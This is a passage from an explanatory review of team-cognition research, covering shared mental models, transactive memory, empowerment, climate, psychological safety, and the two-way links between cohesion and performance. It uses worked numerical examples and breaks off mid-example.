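| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses | One of the drivers has never played before | Team |

The last column follows Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), who argued in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* that the four models cover two subjects, the task and the team. Most researchers who measure more than one kind of model now use these two. The grouping is convenient, but it combines knowing how the team communicates with knowing what each member is good at, and the latter is close to transactive memory. Researchers have also looked beyond the original four models, for instance at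 whether members agree on the timing of their work.

### Measuring similarity and accuracy

Two people can know the same facts about a task and still connect them differently, so researchers usually ask members how ideas are related. Lim and Klein gave soldiers 14 statements about their team's procedures and equipment, such as "The team is highly effective", and asked them to rate how closely each of the 91 possible pairs was related. The program Pathfinder then turned each soldier's ratings into a network that linked the statements he considered closely related. The soldiers did the same with 14 statements about how members work together.

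The similarity of two members' models is the proportion of links that they have in common:

similarity = links found in both networks / all the different links found in either network

If two soldiers' networks have 15 links each and share 5 of them, the two networks together contain 25 different links, and their similarity is 5/25 = 0.20. A team's similarity is the average over all pairs of members. To measure accuracy, Lim and Klein compared each member's network with one based on the ratings of three experienced army captains, then averaged the results across the team.

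After ten weeks together, the mental models of members of the average team had a similarity of only 0.20 for both the task and the team. The captains' models were more similar to one another, at 0.71 for the task and 0.59 for the team. Mental models are therefore shared to different degrees, and even a team that scores well above average may have members who connect most of the ideas differently.

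DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) call measurement the "thorn in the side" of this research. Researchers may also ask members to draw maps of concepts or of causes and effects. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* warns that researchers use the different methods somewhat interchangeably, although few studies have compared them. Pathfinder ratings, for example, can show that a driver connects the wind with the fire's speed, but not which one she thinks causes the other.

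### Agreeing on the wrong order

For a small team with a well-defined task, researchers can ask each member what the team should do and in what order. Suppose two crews of three are responding to a house fire. Their instructor wants them to cut the power, search the house, spray the fire and then soak the roof next door. Before they start, each member writes down the order they plan to follow.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
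|---|---|---|
| First member | Spray, search, power, roof | Power, search, spray, roof |
| Second member | Spray, search, power, roof | Roof, spray, power, search |
| Third member | Spray, search, power, roof | Search, roof, spray, power |

Four steps make six pairs, such as power and spray. A simple measure of a member's accuracy is the share of these pairs that he orders the same way as the instructor. The similarity of two members is the share of pairs that they both order the same way.

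Everyone in Crew A gives the same answers and gets three of the six pairs right, so the crew's accuracy is 0.50 and its similarity is 1. Crew B's members get six, one and two pairs right, so its accuracy is also 0.50. But when its members are compared two at a time, they agree on one, two and three of the six pairs, so its similarity is 0.33.

Crew A will work together smoothly while spraying water into a house with live wiring. Crew B's members will get in one another's way, but their disagreement may lead them to discuss the order, giving the first member a chance to persuade the others. Whether Crew B does better depends on how much time it has and whether the others listen. Crew B's average accuracy does not show that one member has the right answer.

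Agreeing on a wrong model may discourage learning. In a doctoral thesis, Santos found that when teams had inaccurate models of the timing of their work, members with more similar models showed less learning behaviour, perhaps because they had fewer disagreements to make them question their plan.

Measuring accuracy also requires a correct model for comparison. If a task can be done well in several ways, a team could score badly only because it works differently from the expert. A fixed list of concepts causes a similar problem. The dissertation *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing* points out that a team may discuss relevant matters that are missing from the expert's model.

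### Whether similar models help

In the laboratory, similar mental models seem to help by improving how members work together. In a 2000 study by Mathieu and colleagues, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a computer simulation of air combat. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team had better team processes afterwards and performed better. Team processes fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance.

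Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin (2005), in *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models*, ran a similar experiment with 70 undergraduate teams. Teams with more similar task models performed better, partly because they had better processes. Similar team models were linked to better performance only when the models were also of high quality, which the researchers judged by comparing them with the models of several experts. This fits the example of Crew A, since agreeing on a poor plan is of limited use.

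The effect of each kind of model may also depend on the other. In *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005) studied 306 air traffic controllers at 47 airports. They measured whether controllers agreed on which strategy a given cue called for (a task model) and on how the goals of different positions depended on one another (a team model). Neither kind of agreement alone predicted a tower's safety or efficiency, but the combination predicted both. This may be because controllers need both kinds of knowledge to act together. For example, two controllers may agree that a pilot must abandon a landing, but each may expect the other to tell the pilot.

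*Interactive Effects of Team and Task Shared Mental Models* (Mathieu, Rapp and colleagues, 2009), a later study of 422 controllers in 43 US Navy teams, confirmed only part of this result. The combination of shared task and team models again predicted effectiveness, but this time similar task models also predicted it by themselves. Teams with similar task models had more team efficacy, which accounted for that link. A shared task model therefore seems to have some value even without a shared team model.

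Lim and Klein's study of 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army is a good test of the idea outside the laboratory. The army assigned the soldiers to teams at random, so friends with similar views could not choose to serve together. Three weeks after the researchers measured the teams' mental models, assessors rated each team's work on six exercises in the jungle, such as laying an ambush or evacuating the injured.

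| | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Similarity of task models | .29 |
| Similarity of team models | .21 |
| Accuracy of task models | .42 |
| Accuracy of team models | .23 |

Accuracy looks more important than similarity here, at least for task models, but the two are hard to separate. If every member's model matches the experts', the members' models must also match one another, and the similarity and accuracy of task models correlated at .57. With each held constant, their standardized coefficients would be:

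- Similarity: (.29 − .57 × .42) / (1 − .57²) ≈ .07
- Accuracy: (.42 − .57 × .29) / (1 − .57²) ≈ .38

This calculation does not account for differences between the three battalions, which had different trainers and assessors. When Lim and Klein controlled for battalion, the order reversed, with coefficients of .32 for similarity and .19 for accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that both matter, but not that either matters more. Unlike in the 2005 experiment, similarity did not matter more when the models were accurate. Lim and Klein note that such combined effects are hard to detect, and 71 teams may have been too few.

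As with confidence, members may also need to know that they agree. Two drivers who both plan to protect the north side first will still waste time checking with each other if neither knows the other's plan. *Sharing time and goals in dyads* cites several studies that support this.

### Transactive memory

A team can also benefit from differences in what its members know. If four new employees each have time to learn 25 regulations, they can cover 100 by dividing them up but only 25 if they all learn the same ones. Dividing them up works only if everyone knows whom to ask. Researchers call this combination of specialised knowledge and awareness of who knows what a transactive memory system.

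The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s to explain how couples remember things. According to Lewis and Herndon (2011), partners divide the mental work without necessarily planning to. One may keep track of birthdays, for instance, while the other remembers when the car needs a service.

Wegner later compared such a system with a network of computers and described three processes that keep it working. In an office, they might go as follows:

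1. **Directory updating:** colleagues learn that the new accountant knows about export taxes.
2. **Information allocation:** when a letter about export taxes arrives, they pass it to her.
3. **Retrieval coordination:** when a customer asks about export taxes, they go to her first.

The system can fail at any of these points. If she changes jobs and nobody updates the directory, her colleagues will keep sending letters to someone who no longer reads them. Specialisation also makes the team vulnerable, because if one of the four employees leaves, the team loses its knowledge of a quarter of the regulations.

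*Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on transactive memory in work groups. The researchers taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those trained in groups stayed with the same people, while those trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios.

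People who have trained together may also like one another more or try harder, which could explain the result without transactive memory. The researchers therefore analysed videotapes of the groups for several cognitive and social factors, and concluded that training together helped mainly by creating a transactive memory system. The experiment gives strong evidence that joint training improves performance, because the researchers controlled how people trained. The evidence that transactive memory explains the improvement is weaker, since it depends on what the videotapes could reveal about the groups.

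Later studies cited in the 2008 review by Mathieu and colleagues suggest that transactive memory helps teams apply what they learned on one task to new ones. The review also cites an experiment in which stress harmed teams' performance by weakening both their shared mental models and their transactive memory. Teams under stress may therefore lose track of who knows what when they most need answers quickly.

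### Strategic consensus

Strategic consensus is agreement among managers about an organisation's priorities. It is narrower than a shared mental model, because managers can agree that growth comes first and still have different ideas about how to achieve it. According to the 2008 review, consensus in top management teams is related to the organisation's performance, and each seems to affect the other.

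However, more consensus is not necessarily better at every stage. In one study cited in the review, successful management teams began without consensus and moved towards it near the end of their time together. Similarly, Goncalo and colleagues found that student teams did better when they argued early on about how to organise their work. A team that agrees on its priorities in the first week may not have considered the alternatives.

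### What shared knowledge adds

The largest summaries of this research use the term "team cognition" for shared mental models, transactive memory and similar states. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Team cognition had a corrected correlation of .43 with team processes, .37 with motivational states such as cohesion, and .38 with performance. The correlation with performance corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variance.

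The link between shared knowledge and performance was .44 when observers rated the team's work and .31 for objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed. As with cohesion, observers' impressions may inflate the ratings, so the lower figure is probably the safer estimate.

Teams that understand their work in similar ways may also be more cohesive and better coordinated, and this could be why they perform well. To test this, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted performance from cohesion and team processes, which together explained 11.6 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4 per cent. Team cognition therefore seems to matter to performance beyond its links with cohesion and team processes.

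The 6.8 points warrant caution because the correlations behind them came from three different meta-analyses, so the calculation doesn't describe any actual set of teams. The calculation also used cohesion as the only measure of motivation. Team efficacy predicts performance at least as well as cohesion does, and in the Navy towers it accounted for the link between similar task models and effectiveness. Including efficacy might have left less for team cognition to explain.

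Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), updated the analysis with 128 studies. The overall correlation with performance was similar, at .35, and team cognition now added 5 percentage points. But the order of shared mental models and transactive memory was reversed:

| Corrected correlation | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models and performance | .32 | .39 |
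| Transactive memory and performance | .44 | .29 |
| Shared mental models and team processes | .29 | .32 |
| Transactive memory and team processes | .62 | .44 |

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and spread out, so members now rely more on a common understanding of the work, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2017 figures include the earlier studies, so the newer studies must have differed a great deal from them. If studies are weighted by number of teams, the newer ones would need an average correlation with performance of roughly .45 for shared mental models and .19 for transactive memory. Teams probably did not change that much in a few years. More likely, the newer studies covered different kinds of teams or used different measures. Neither meta-analysis is a good reason to tell a manager that one kind of knowledge matters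 more than the other.

Transactive memory also correlates highly with team processes partly because many measures of it include coordination. In the 2010 analysis, these general measures correlated at .68 with team processes, compared with .55 for measures of specialisation alone. The correlations with performance were .47 and .35 respectively.

### Construct or metaphor

A team has no mind of its own, so "team mental model" could be a figure of speech, like a company's "memory". Klimoski and Mohammed raised this possibility in a 1994 paper, *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?* To be a scientific construct, a team mental model has to be something researchers can define, measure and distinguish from other properties of the team. In a 2010 review, *Metaphor No More*, Mohammed and two colleagues concluded that it was a construct.

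The evidence supports this answer if "team mental model" means a pattern in what individual members know. Researchers can calculate similarity and accuracy from members' separate answers, without assuming that the team itself has a mind. In the combat teams, these scores predicted how well soldiers would do three weeks later. But DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found more than 50 terms for team cognition in the literature, and different ways of measuring a shared mental model may not measure the same thing, so the soundness of the concept depends on the measure a study uses.

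The case for treating transactive memory as a property of the team is stronger, because no single member can have specialised knowledge that is divided among several people. But *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review, finds that it is still difficult to measure emergence, meaning whether a group's memory is more than the sum of its members' memories. A strict test would compare what members remember as a group with everything they can remember separately. The radio experiment compared groups that had trained in different ways, so it did not settle this question.

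### Knowledge or interaction

In *Interactive Team Cognition*, Cooke and colleagues (2013) argue that team cognition is an activity rather than a property of the team or a product of its work. In their view, it consists of how members interact, so researchers should study the whole team in the setting where it works, because questioning members separately and comparing their answers would miss that interaction.

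The firefighting crew shows why this view is attractive. When the wind turns, the spotter sees it first, the commander hears about it over the radio, and the drivers move their trucks. The crew responds intelligently to news that no questionnaire completed beforehand could have included. The members don't need similar knowledge, as long as the right message reaches the right person in time. The 2000 flight simulation also partly fits this view, because similar models were related to performance only through what the pairs did together.

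However, interaction alone cannot easily explain how a team retains what it has learned. The groups that had trained together on the radios still had an advantage a week later, so their members must have remembered something. Team cognition also predicted performance in the meta-analysis when processes were held constant. Cooke and colleagues could reply that ratings of teamwork are too crude to capture the timing and content of messages, and that better measures of interaction might explain more of the difference.

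Part of the dispute is about words. Under the definitions of Marks and colleagues, interaction is a team process and the knowledge that remains afterwards is an emergent state. Each side can therefore be right about what it calls cognition. Kozlowski and Ilgen, quoted by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, connect the two by saying that "process begets structure, which in turn guides process". For example, the drivers learn from repeated radio calls what the spotter will report, and this knowledge shapes how they use the radio.

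The two views differ on what to expect when communication fails. If the radio breaks, a crew whose success depends on exchanging messages should lose most of its advantage over other crews. A crew whose members have accurate and similar models should keep more of its advantage, because each driver can still work out where the others will go. An experiment could compare both kinds of crew with and without a working radio, but it would also have to keep the drivers from watching one another, since that is a form of interaction.

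## Empowerment, climate and psychological safety

A driver in the firefighting crew may know where the fire will go next and still wait for the commander's permission to move her truck. Whether she acts depends on whether she thinks the crew is allowed to decide for itself, what she thinks its priorities are, and whether she expects the others to blame her if she is wrong. When members share such beliefs, researchers call them empowerment, climate and psychological safety, respectively.

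### Authority and the belief in it

Researchers call a team's belief in its own authority psychological empowerment, to distinguish it from structural empowerment, the authority it actually has.

A team can have formal authority without feeling empowered, and it can feel empowered without formal authority. Suppose a hospital lets the nurses on a ward draw up their own rota, but a manager overrules the first two they produce. The nurses still have the authority, but they may stop believing in it and ask the manager before they change anything. Nurses on another ward were never given that authority, but they have swapped shifts among themselves for years and regard the rota as theirs, so they will behave like an empowered team until somebody objects.

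Managers can also encourage employees to believe they are empowered, by saying that they trust and empower them, without giving them the support, information or resources they need, as Dennerlein describes in *The Forgotten Side of Empowering Your Workforce*.

Seibert, Silver and Randolph (2004) measured an organisation's empowering structures and practices separately from employees' own sense of empowerment and found the two distinct. The structures and practices were linked to employees' performance and job satisfaction through that sense of empowerment, which suggests that delegated authority helps partly because employees believe they have it.

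### Whether empowered teams do better

In *Beyond Self-Management*, Kirkman and Rosen (1999) studied 111 teams at two textile manufacturers, a high-technology manufacturer and an insurance company. They define empowerment as having four parts: potency, meaningfulness (the work is worthwhile), autonomy (the team is free to decide how to do it) and impact (the work matters to the organisation). They had 98 of the teams discuss 26 statements and agree on a single answer to each, instead of averaging members' answers. Leaders from outside the teams rated productivity and customer service, and members rated their own job satisfaction. The table shows the correlations.

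| | Productivity | Customer service | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potency | .60 | .40 | .29 |
| Meaningfulness | .55 | .27 | .36 |
| Autonomy | .45 | .28 | .54 |
| Impact | .63 | .40 | .36 |
| Empowerment as a whole | .64 | .38 | .48 |

Autonomy, the part of empowerment closest to a belief in one's authority, had the weakest link with productivity and the strongest with satisfaction. Potency alone predicted productivity almost as well as the whole scale. Much of what looks like an effect of empowerment on productivity could therefore be the familiar link between confidence and performance. But the parts are hard to separate, because three of them correlated with one another at .69 to .80.

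Combining the parts into one score can also hide a very low rating on one of them. A team that rated its autonomy at 1 out of 7 and everything else at 7 would average 5.5, slightly above the study's team average of 5.31. Kirkman and Rosen thought that such a team was probably not truly empowered. But in a 2004 follow-up, *The Impact of Team Empowerment on Virtual Team Performance*, they and their colleagues accepted that a team with little autonomy can still experience empowerment if the other parts are high enough. The earlier position is easier to defend, because it would be odd to call a team empowered if it thinks it isn't allowed to decide anything, even if it is confident and proud of its work.

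The follow-up covered 35 sales and service teams whose members worked in different places. More empowered teams improved their work processes more and had more satisfied customers. The link between empowerment and process improvement was stronger in teams that met face to face less often. Kirkman and colleagues had expected this, because a leader who rarely sees the members has fewer ways to coach or reward them, so their work depends more on their own motivation.

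Leaders' ratings are a weak point of the 1999 study because a leader who praises a team's results may make its members feel more potent. Mathieu, Gilson and Ruddy (2006), in *Empowerment and team effectiveness*, avoided part of this problem by using company records of performance and customer satisfaction for 121 teams of service technicians. Empowerment was linked to both through team processes. When the researchers separated these processes, performance was related to what members did during the work, while customer satisfaction had a marginal link with planning. A sense of authority seems to help when it leads a team to plan or coordinate better.

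Kukenberger, Mathieu and Ruddy (2015), in *A Cross-Level Test of Empowerment and Process Influences on Members' Informal Learning*, surveyed 67 teams of service engineers before and after an intervention. The changes it produced in empowerment and team processes helped to explain members' informal learning and their commitment to the team. This is better evidence of an effect than a single survey would provide, though it concerns learning and commitment rather than the quality of the work.

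*Antecedents and Consequences of Psychological and Team Empowerment in Organizations*, a meta-analysis by Seibert, Wang and Courtright (2011), confirmed that more empowered teams tend to perform better. It also found that empowerment's links with its causes and results were about as strong for individuals as for teams. Seibert and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the theory works at both levels, but the similarity gives no reason to think that sharing a belief in their empowerment does more for team members than holding it separately.

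More authority helps some teams more than others. Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé (2022), in *Putting the team in the driver's seat*, combined studies of team autonomy and found that it improved performance indirectly, through how members handled the task and one another. Autonomy had less effect on how they handled the task when the work was routine. A team packing identical boxes, for example, has few decisions to make, so it gains less from autonomy.

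### Why climate was divided

In 1975 Benjamin Schneider urged researchers to study particular kinds of climate rather than members' general sense of the norms around them. Restaurant kitchen staff, for example, may insist on serving every dish hot but pay little attention to burns and cuts. A general climate score would place this kitchen somewhere in the middle and predict both customer satisfaction and injuries poorly. Asking about service and safety separately gives a prediction for each.

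Safety climate concerns how seriously a team takes accident prevention. Zohar (2000) measured it in work groups at a manufacturing company. Members of the same group gave similar ratings, groups differed from one another, and the ratings predicted the groups' later accident rates. These accidents came after the survey, so they cannot have influenced the answers, though earlier accidents could have. The result is still stronger than a correlation between two questionnaires because the outcome was injuries rather than opinions.

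More rules do not necessarily make a team safer. In hospital units, Katz-Navon and colleagues (2005) found a curved relation between treatment errors and how detailed staff thought the safety procedures were. The relation depended on how highly staff thought their unit prioritized safety. Staff may stop following a long list of instructions if they see that speed matters more than safety.

Service climate concerns how much the organisation cares about its customers. In a study of 56 supermarket departments, Schneider and colleagues (2005) found that employees in departments with a better service climate went further out of their way for customers, and this behaviour linked the climate to customer satisfaction.

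Justice climate concerns how fairly the group as a whole is treated. Colquitt, Noe and Jackson (2002) found that teams performed better and had less absence when they saw decisions about them as fairly made. The effect was larger when members agreed more about how fair the decisions were. This is further evidence that members' agreement can matter in addition to their average rating, as it did for potency in the retail banking teams.

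### Psychological safety

Psychological safety concerns what happens to members who ask for help or admit mistakes, unlike safety climate, which concerns injuries. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, calls such behaviour interpersonal risk taking. Asking for help is risky because it can make a member look incompetent to people who influence their promotion. Staying silent avoids that risk but deprives the team of information it needs.

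Edmondson had earlier found that teams in the same hospital differed greatly in how safe nurses felt reporting mistakes. One nurse said that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse in another team said, "You get put on trial!" If members of the second team hide their errors, it will have fewer on file and may look safer for patients.

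Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesion, permissiveness and constant good cheer, but says that it grows out of mutual trust and respect. One statement in her questionnaire is that it is safe to take a risk in the team, which fits the definition. Another is that nobody in the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, which is close to benevolence, one of the bases of trust. A high score may therefore reflect trust in teammates as well as freedom to speak.

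### The path through learning

Edmondson tested her account at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, which ranged from production crews to groups designing new products. Two or three managers outside each team who received its work rated its performance and its learning behaviour, which means asking for feedback, sharing information, discussing errors and experimenting.

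Members of one design team talked to more than a hundred customers and adjusted the project's goal as a result. Another design team hired a firm to interview customers. One of its members recalled that colleagues had not wanted to question the assignment from management because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped".

Members' ratings of psychological safety had an intraclass correlation of .39, compared with .03 for their own motivation, which should not be a property of the team. Teams within the same company therefore differed in psychological safety.

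According to the theory, psychological safety improves performance because it leads to learning behaviour. Edmondson first predicted the outside managers' performance ratings from psychological safety alone and got a coefficient of .67. When she added learning behaviour, the coefficient for safety fell to .25 and was no longer statistically significant, while learning behaviour had a coefficient of .60. This is the expected pattern if safety improves performance through learning.

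Safety may also affect performance by other paths, however. The reported p-value of .42 implies a standard error of about .31 for the estimate of .25, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −.37 to .87. The data are therefore compatible with either no direct effect of safety on performance or a large one. Members' ratings of safety and learning correlated at .80, which makes their effects hard to separate in 51 teams. The link between safety and learning is better supported, because the correlation was still .60 when outsiders rated the learning.

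Edmondson also asked whether team efficacy matters for learning. A member who has made a mistake might want to know both that the others will not reject her and that the team can do something useful with the news. Efficacy did not help predict learning beyond psychological safety when members rated their own learning, but both predicted it when outsiders did the rating. The outsiders' ratings are the better test because members who like their team may rate everything about it highly, so efficacy may also matter.

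Organisational support and coaching by the leader together accounted for about half of the differences in psychological safety between teams, though the effect of coaching fell just short of statistical significance. The link with coaching did not hold in every team. One help desk remained full of conflict although its leader reportedly tried to help. A product team argued energetically and sought feedback despite having an easy-going, passive leader.

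A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues supports the general link, finding that psychologically safer teams tend to perform better. But most of the studies it included surveyed teams only once, so performing well may also have made people feel safe.

The benefit of psychological safety probably depends on the work. Edmondson points out that learning behaviour takes time and may not help, so a team with a highly repetitive task and little to improve could end up worse off for it. For such a team, more psychological safety might be pleasant without affecting output.

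### A perishable good

Psychological safety does not always increase as team members get to know one another. In *Safe Today, Tomorrow, and Together*, Fyhn (2022) followed teams from their formation over shorter and longer periods, including some on long-term projects. Psychological safety rose in some periods and fell in others, and these changes were related to what the teams did. Fyhn therefore calls it a perishable good, and groups the relevant practices under connecting, clarifying, supporting and performing.

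In Edmondson's data, teams ranged in age from four months to about seven years, but how long members had been in a team made no detectable difference to how safe they felt. A project team might begin each week with everyone naming something that went wrong. If it drops the habit when a deadline approaches, members have fewer recent signs that admitting a mistake is harmless, even though they know one another better. Case studies cannot fully establish whether supporting one another makes members feel safe, because members who already feel safe also find it easier to support one another.

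### One safe member among the unsafe

Edmondson expected team members to form similar views of psychological safety because they experience the same events. Fyhn examined management teams in which these views differed. In exploratory analyses, he found that teams with low average psychological safety did better if at least one member felt safe, so agreement was not always an advantage.

One explanation is that a single voice is sometimes enough. Imagine two management teams of five who have all noticed the same flaw in a plan. On a scale from 1 to 7, everyone in the first team rates psychological safety at 2. In the second, four members rate it at 1 and one at 6, so the average is also 2. Suppose the chance that a member mentions the flaw is 5 per cent at a rating of 1, 20 per cent at 2 and 80 per cent at 6. The chance that somebody mentions it is then:

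- First team: 1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67 per cent
- Second team: 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 84 per cent

In a team where everyone rates safety at 6, somebody is almost certain to speak, which would explain why disagreement helps only when the average is low. The advantage also disappears if each member knows something different, because the confident member cannot report what only the others know. Each team would then share one of the five pieces of information on average.

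A simpler possibility is that agreement strengthens the effect of whatever the members agree on, as it did with justice climate. If all five managers are sure that honesty will harm them, nobody has a reason to test the belief. A less certain colleague might ask an awkward question and come to no harm, which would give the others some evidence against it.

It also matters who the safe member is. A chief executive may feel safe because nobody in the room can punish her, and she may be the reason the others are afraid. Her team might then perform well because she decides quickly, which would have little to do with anyone speaking up. Researchers could check for this by recording who feels safe and who raises problems in meetings. Until they replicate the finding in a study designed to test it, it is a reason to look at individual ratings before averaging them, but it hardly justifies leaving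 the other members afraid.

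## How the states change over time and feed back on performance

Emergent states change by definition, but most studies measure them only once. In a 2019 review of ten years of research on team effectiveness, Mathieu and colleagues counted 327 cross-sectional studies, which collect data at a single point in time, and 83 longitudinal ones, which return to the same teams. Those figures cover all kinds of team research, and the gap is wider for cohesion, the most studied state. A database search by Fyhn and colleagues returned more than 2,300 studies of cohesion in teams, only 40 of which treated it as something that changes.

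### No common path

Fyhn and colleagues found 115 papers published up to 2020 that followed a state over time. Some papers contain several studies or cover several states, so the table has 120 entries. The "Others" row combines climate, psychological safety, identification with the team and engagement in its work.

| State | Studies | Stable | Rose | Fell | Mixed or curved | Changed, direction unclear |
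|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 38 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Trust | 26 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Shared knowledge | 24 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence | 17 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 15 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 46 | 27 | 14 | 16 | 17 |

States changed in 62 per cent of the studies but rose in fewer than a quarter. Trust fell in five studies and rose in only four. One likely reason for the declines is that swift trust starts high, because it rests on optimistic expectations, and can fall when the work doesn't meet them.

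An average can also hide changes in individual teams. If half the teams in a study gain a point of trust and half lose one, the average stays the same and trust looks stable. Preast, whose 2012 study is among the 115 papers, followed teams for 15 weeks and found that trust rose in some, fell in some, stayed level in some, and followed a U-shaped or S-shaped curve in others.

The counts also give a study of 20 teams the same weight as a study of 200, even though a small study can easily miss a real change. They also combine different kinds of change. Researchers usually measure trust by its average level, but measure shared knowledge by how similar members' answers are. The finding that shared knowledge changes most often may therefore be partly due to how researchers measure it.

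### Two surveys or three

Forty-two per cent of the studies that measured a state twice found a change, compared with 76 per cent of those that measured it at least three times. Two surveys cannot show a rise followed by a fall. Bartone and Adler (1999), for instance, studied a medical task force on a military deployment. Its members grew more cohesive while they could use their skills to help people, but their motivation and cohesion dropped in the second half of the mission. Surveys at only the start and end would have made cohesion look fairly stable.

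Curved paths don't account for the whole difference. Excluding the 16 studies that found them, 36 (69 per cent) of the other 52 studies with three or more surveys still found a change. A steady trend is easier to detect with more surveys, but random variation is also more likely to look like one.

The effect of study length is less clear. States changed in 76 per cent of studies shorter than a week and in 54 per cent of those longer than a semester. But 12 of the 17 shortest studies were about shared knowledge, so the difference may come from the state studied rather than the study's length.

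### What moves a state

Performance, conflict, communication and feedback are the influences researchers have studied most often. Performance appears in 64 of the 115 papers. Researchers have treated performance, conflict and communication as both causes and results of changes in a state, but feedback only as a cause.

The kind of feedback may matter. Santos and Passos (2013) found that members' mental models did not become more similar during a five-week strategy competition. They suggested that the teams had too little time to interact and received feedback only on how well they had done. When a team sees only a poor score, each member can blame a different cause.

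Time together does not reliably change these states by itself. In one study, awareness of who knows what grew over five weeks, but two studies that lasted two days found no increase in the similarity of mental models. Among teams on a military exercise, the challenges they faced affected cohesion more than the time they spent together did. Changes in membership can also undo progress. A helicopter crew on deployment became better at reflecting on its work as trust grew, but had setbacks when members rotated out.

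Early habits can be hard to change. In Jarvenpaa and Leidner's 1999 study of virtual student teams, the first messages shaped how members interacted afterward, and very few teams moved from low trust to high trust. A leader who wants to prevent low trust may therefore have more influence in the first few days than later in the project.

### Early and late states

A state's effect may depend on when it develops. Kilduff and colleagues (2000) reported that successful management teams reached consensus late, after keeping several interpretations open. Mohammed and colleagues (2015) found that shared mental models of a task's timing affected performance more when they formed later. Both results fit the finding that confidence can come too early, since a team that agrees on the first day may do so before learning much about the work.

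Some of these results may be due to measurement. Carter and colleagues argue that members of new teams may answer questions about a state before they have a settled opinion. Early ratings would then predict performance poorly even if the state mattered just as much from the beginning. This could explain why a link grows stronger with time, but not why early confidence would predict worse results.

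### Which comes first

To separate the effect of cohesion on performance from the effect of performance on cohesion, researchers often use a cross-lagged model. They measure both at least twice and estimate two equations:

later cohesion = a × earlier cohesion + b × earlier performance

later performance = c × earlier performance + d × earlier cohesion

The cross-effects are b and d. If b is positive and d is zero, success makes teams more cohesive, but cohesion has no effect on success. If both are positive, success and cohesion increase each other.

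Mathieu and three colleagues tested whether cohesion and performance affect each other in *Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance relationships*. They first pooled 17 earlier studies and found effects in both directions, which they called "a remarkably balanced reciprocal relationship". They then followed 205 students in 57 teams that competed in a business simulation for ten weeks. Cohesion and performance again affected each other, but the effect of cohesion on later performance was significantly stronger than the reverse. The effect of cohesion also grew over the ten weeks, while the reverse effect stayed about the same. The results were mostly the same in a second group of students.

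The researchers also measured members' academic ability and how much they shared leadership. Teams with higher academic ability performed better but were no more cohesive, so ability is unlikely to explain the link between cohesion and performance. Teams that shared leadership were more cohesive, but shared leadership was not directly linked to performance.

*Exploring the Dynamic Team Cohesion–Performance and Coordination–Performance Relationships of Newly Formed Teams* (Braun, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2020) followed 42 new teams of three through ten rounds of a task in two and a half hours. Cohesion predicted performance in the next round, and performance predicted later cohesion, but this time the link weakened as the teams worked together. Coordination also predicted later performance, but performance did not predict later coordination. Good results therefore seem to have made teams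 closer but not better organised.

Ten rounds in an afternoon may not be comparable with ten weeks of running a company. Members who are learning a new task improve quickly, and by the end their skill may matter more than their commitment. In a longer project, members have more occasions to give up, and those in a cohesive team keep working.

Helping among members may also matter more for cohesion early in a team's life. Vazquez (2019), in *The Influence of Team Cohesion and Contextual Performance on Project Team Performance*, surveyed 40 student teams three times during another ten-week business simulation. She measured contextual performance, which means helping and cooperating beyond one's assigned duties. Between the first two surveys, helping predicted later cohesion more strongly than cohesion predicted later helping, but this difference did not appear between the second and third.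 Perhaps members learn more from a teammate's help when they don't yet know each other well.

Of the 115 papers, 13 examined the link between cohesion and performance. Three concluded that performance leads to cohesion, two that cohesion leads to performance, and five that neither direction dominates. The other three found a correlation but did not address its direction. Mullen and Copper had earlier concluded from the studies with repeated measurements that performance affects cohesion more directly than cohesion affects performance. There is therefore good evidence that each affects the other to some extent, but it is unclear which effect is stronger.

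Researchers have also found that team efficacy, potency and shared knowledge each have a two-way link with performance. The results for trust are less consistent. Several longitudinal studies found that trust improved later performance, but Preast found no such effect, and Miles (2016) found that high early trust could harm performance.

As with confidence, a third factor, such as a better leader, could raise both cohesion and performance. Unless a cross-lagged model accounts for lasting differences between teams, part of the leader's influence may show up as an effect of cohesion.

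### When a loop becomes a spiral

If confidence improves performance and performance improves confidence, a small success might set off a series of larger ones. In 1995 Lindsley, Brass and Thomas called these patterns efficacy-performance spirals, and thought they could occur in individuals, groups and whole organisations. A spiral can run upwards or downwards, and it may correct itself.

A two-way effect is not enough to produce a spiral, as a made-up example shows. Let S be how far the firefighting crew's confidence is above its usual level, and P how far its performance is above its usual level. After each exercise, the new values are:

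S′ = 0.6S + 0.3P

P′ = 0.6P + 0.2S

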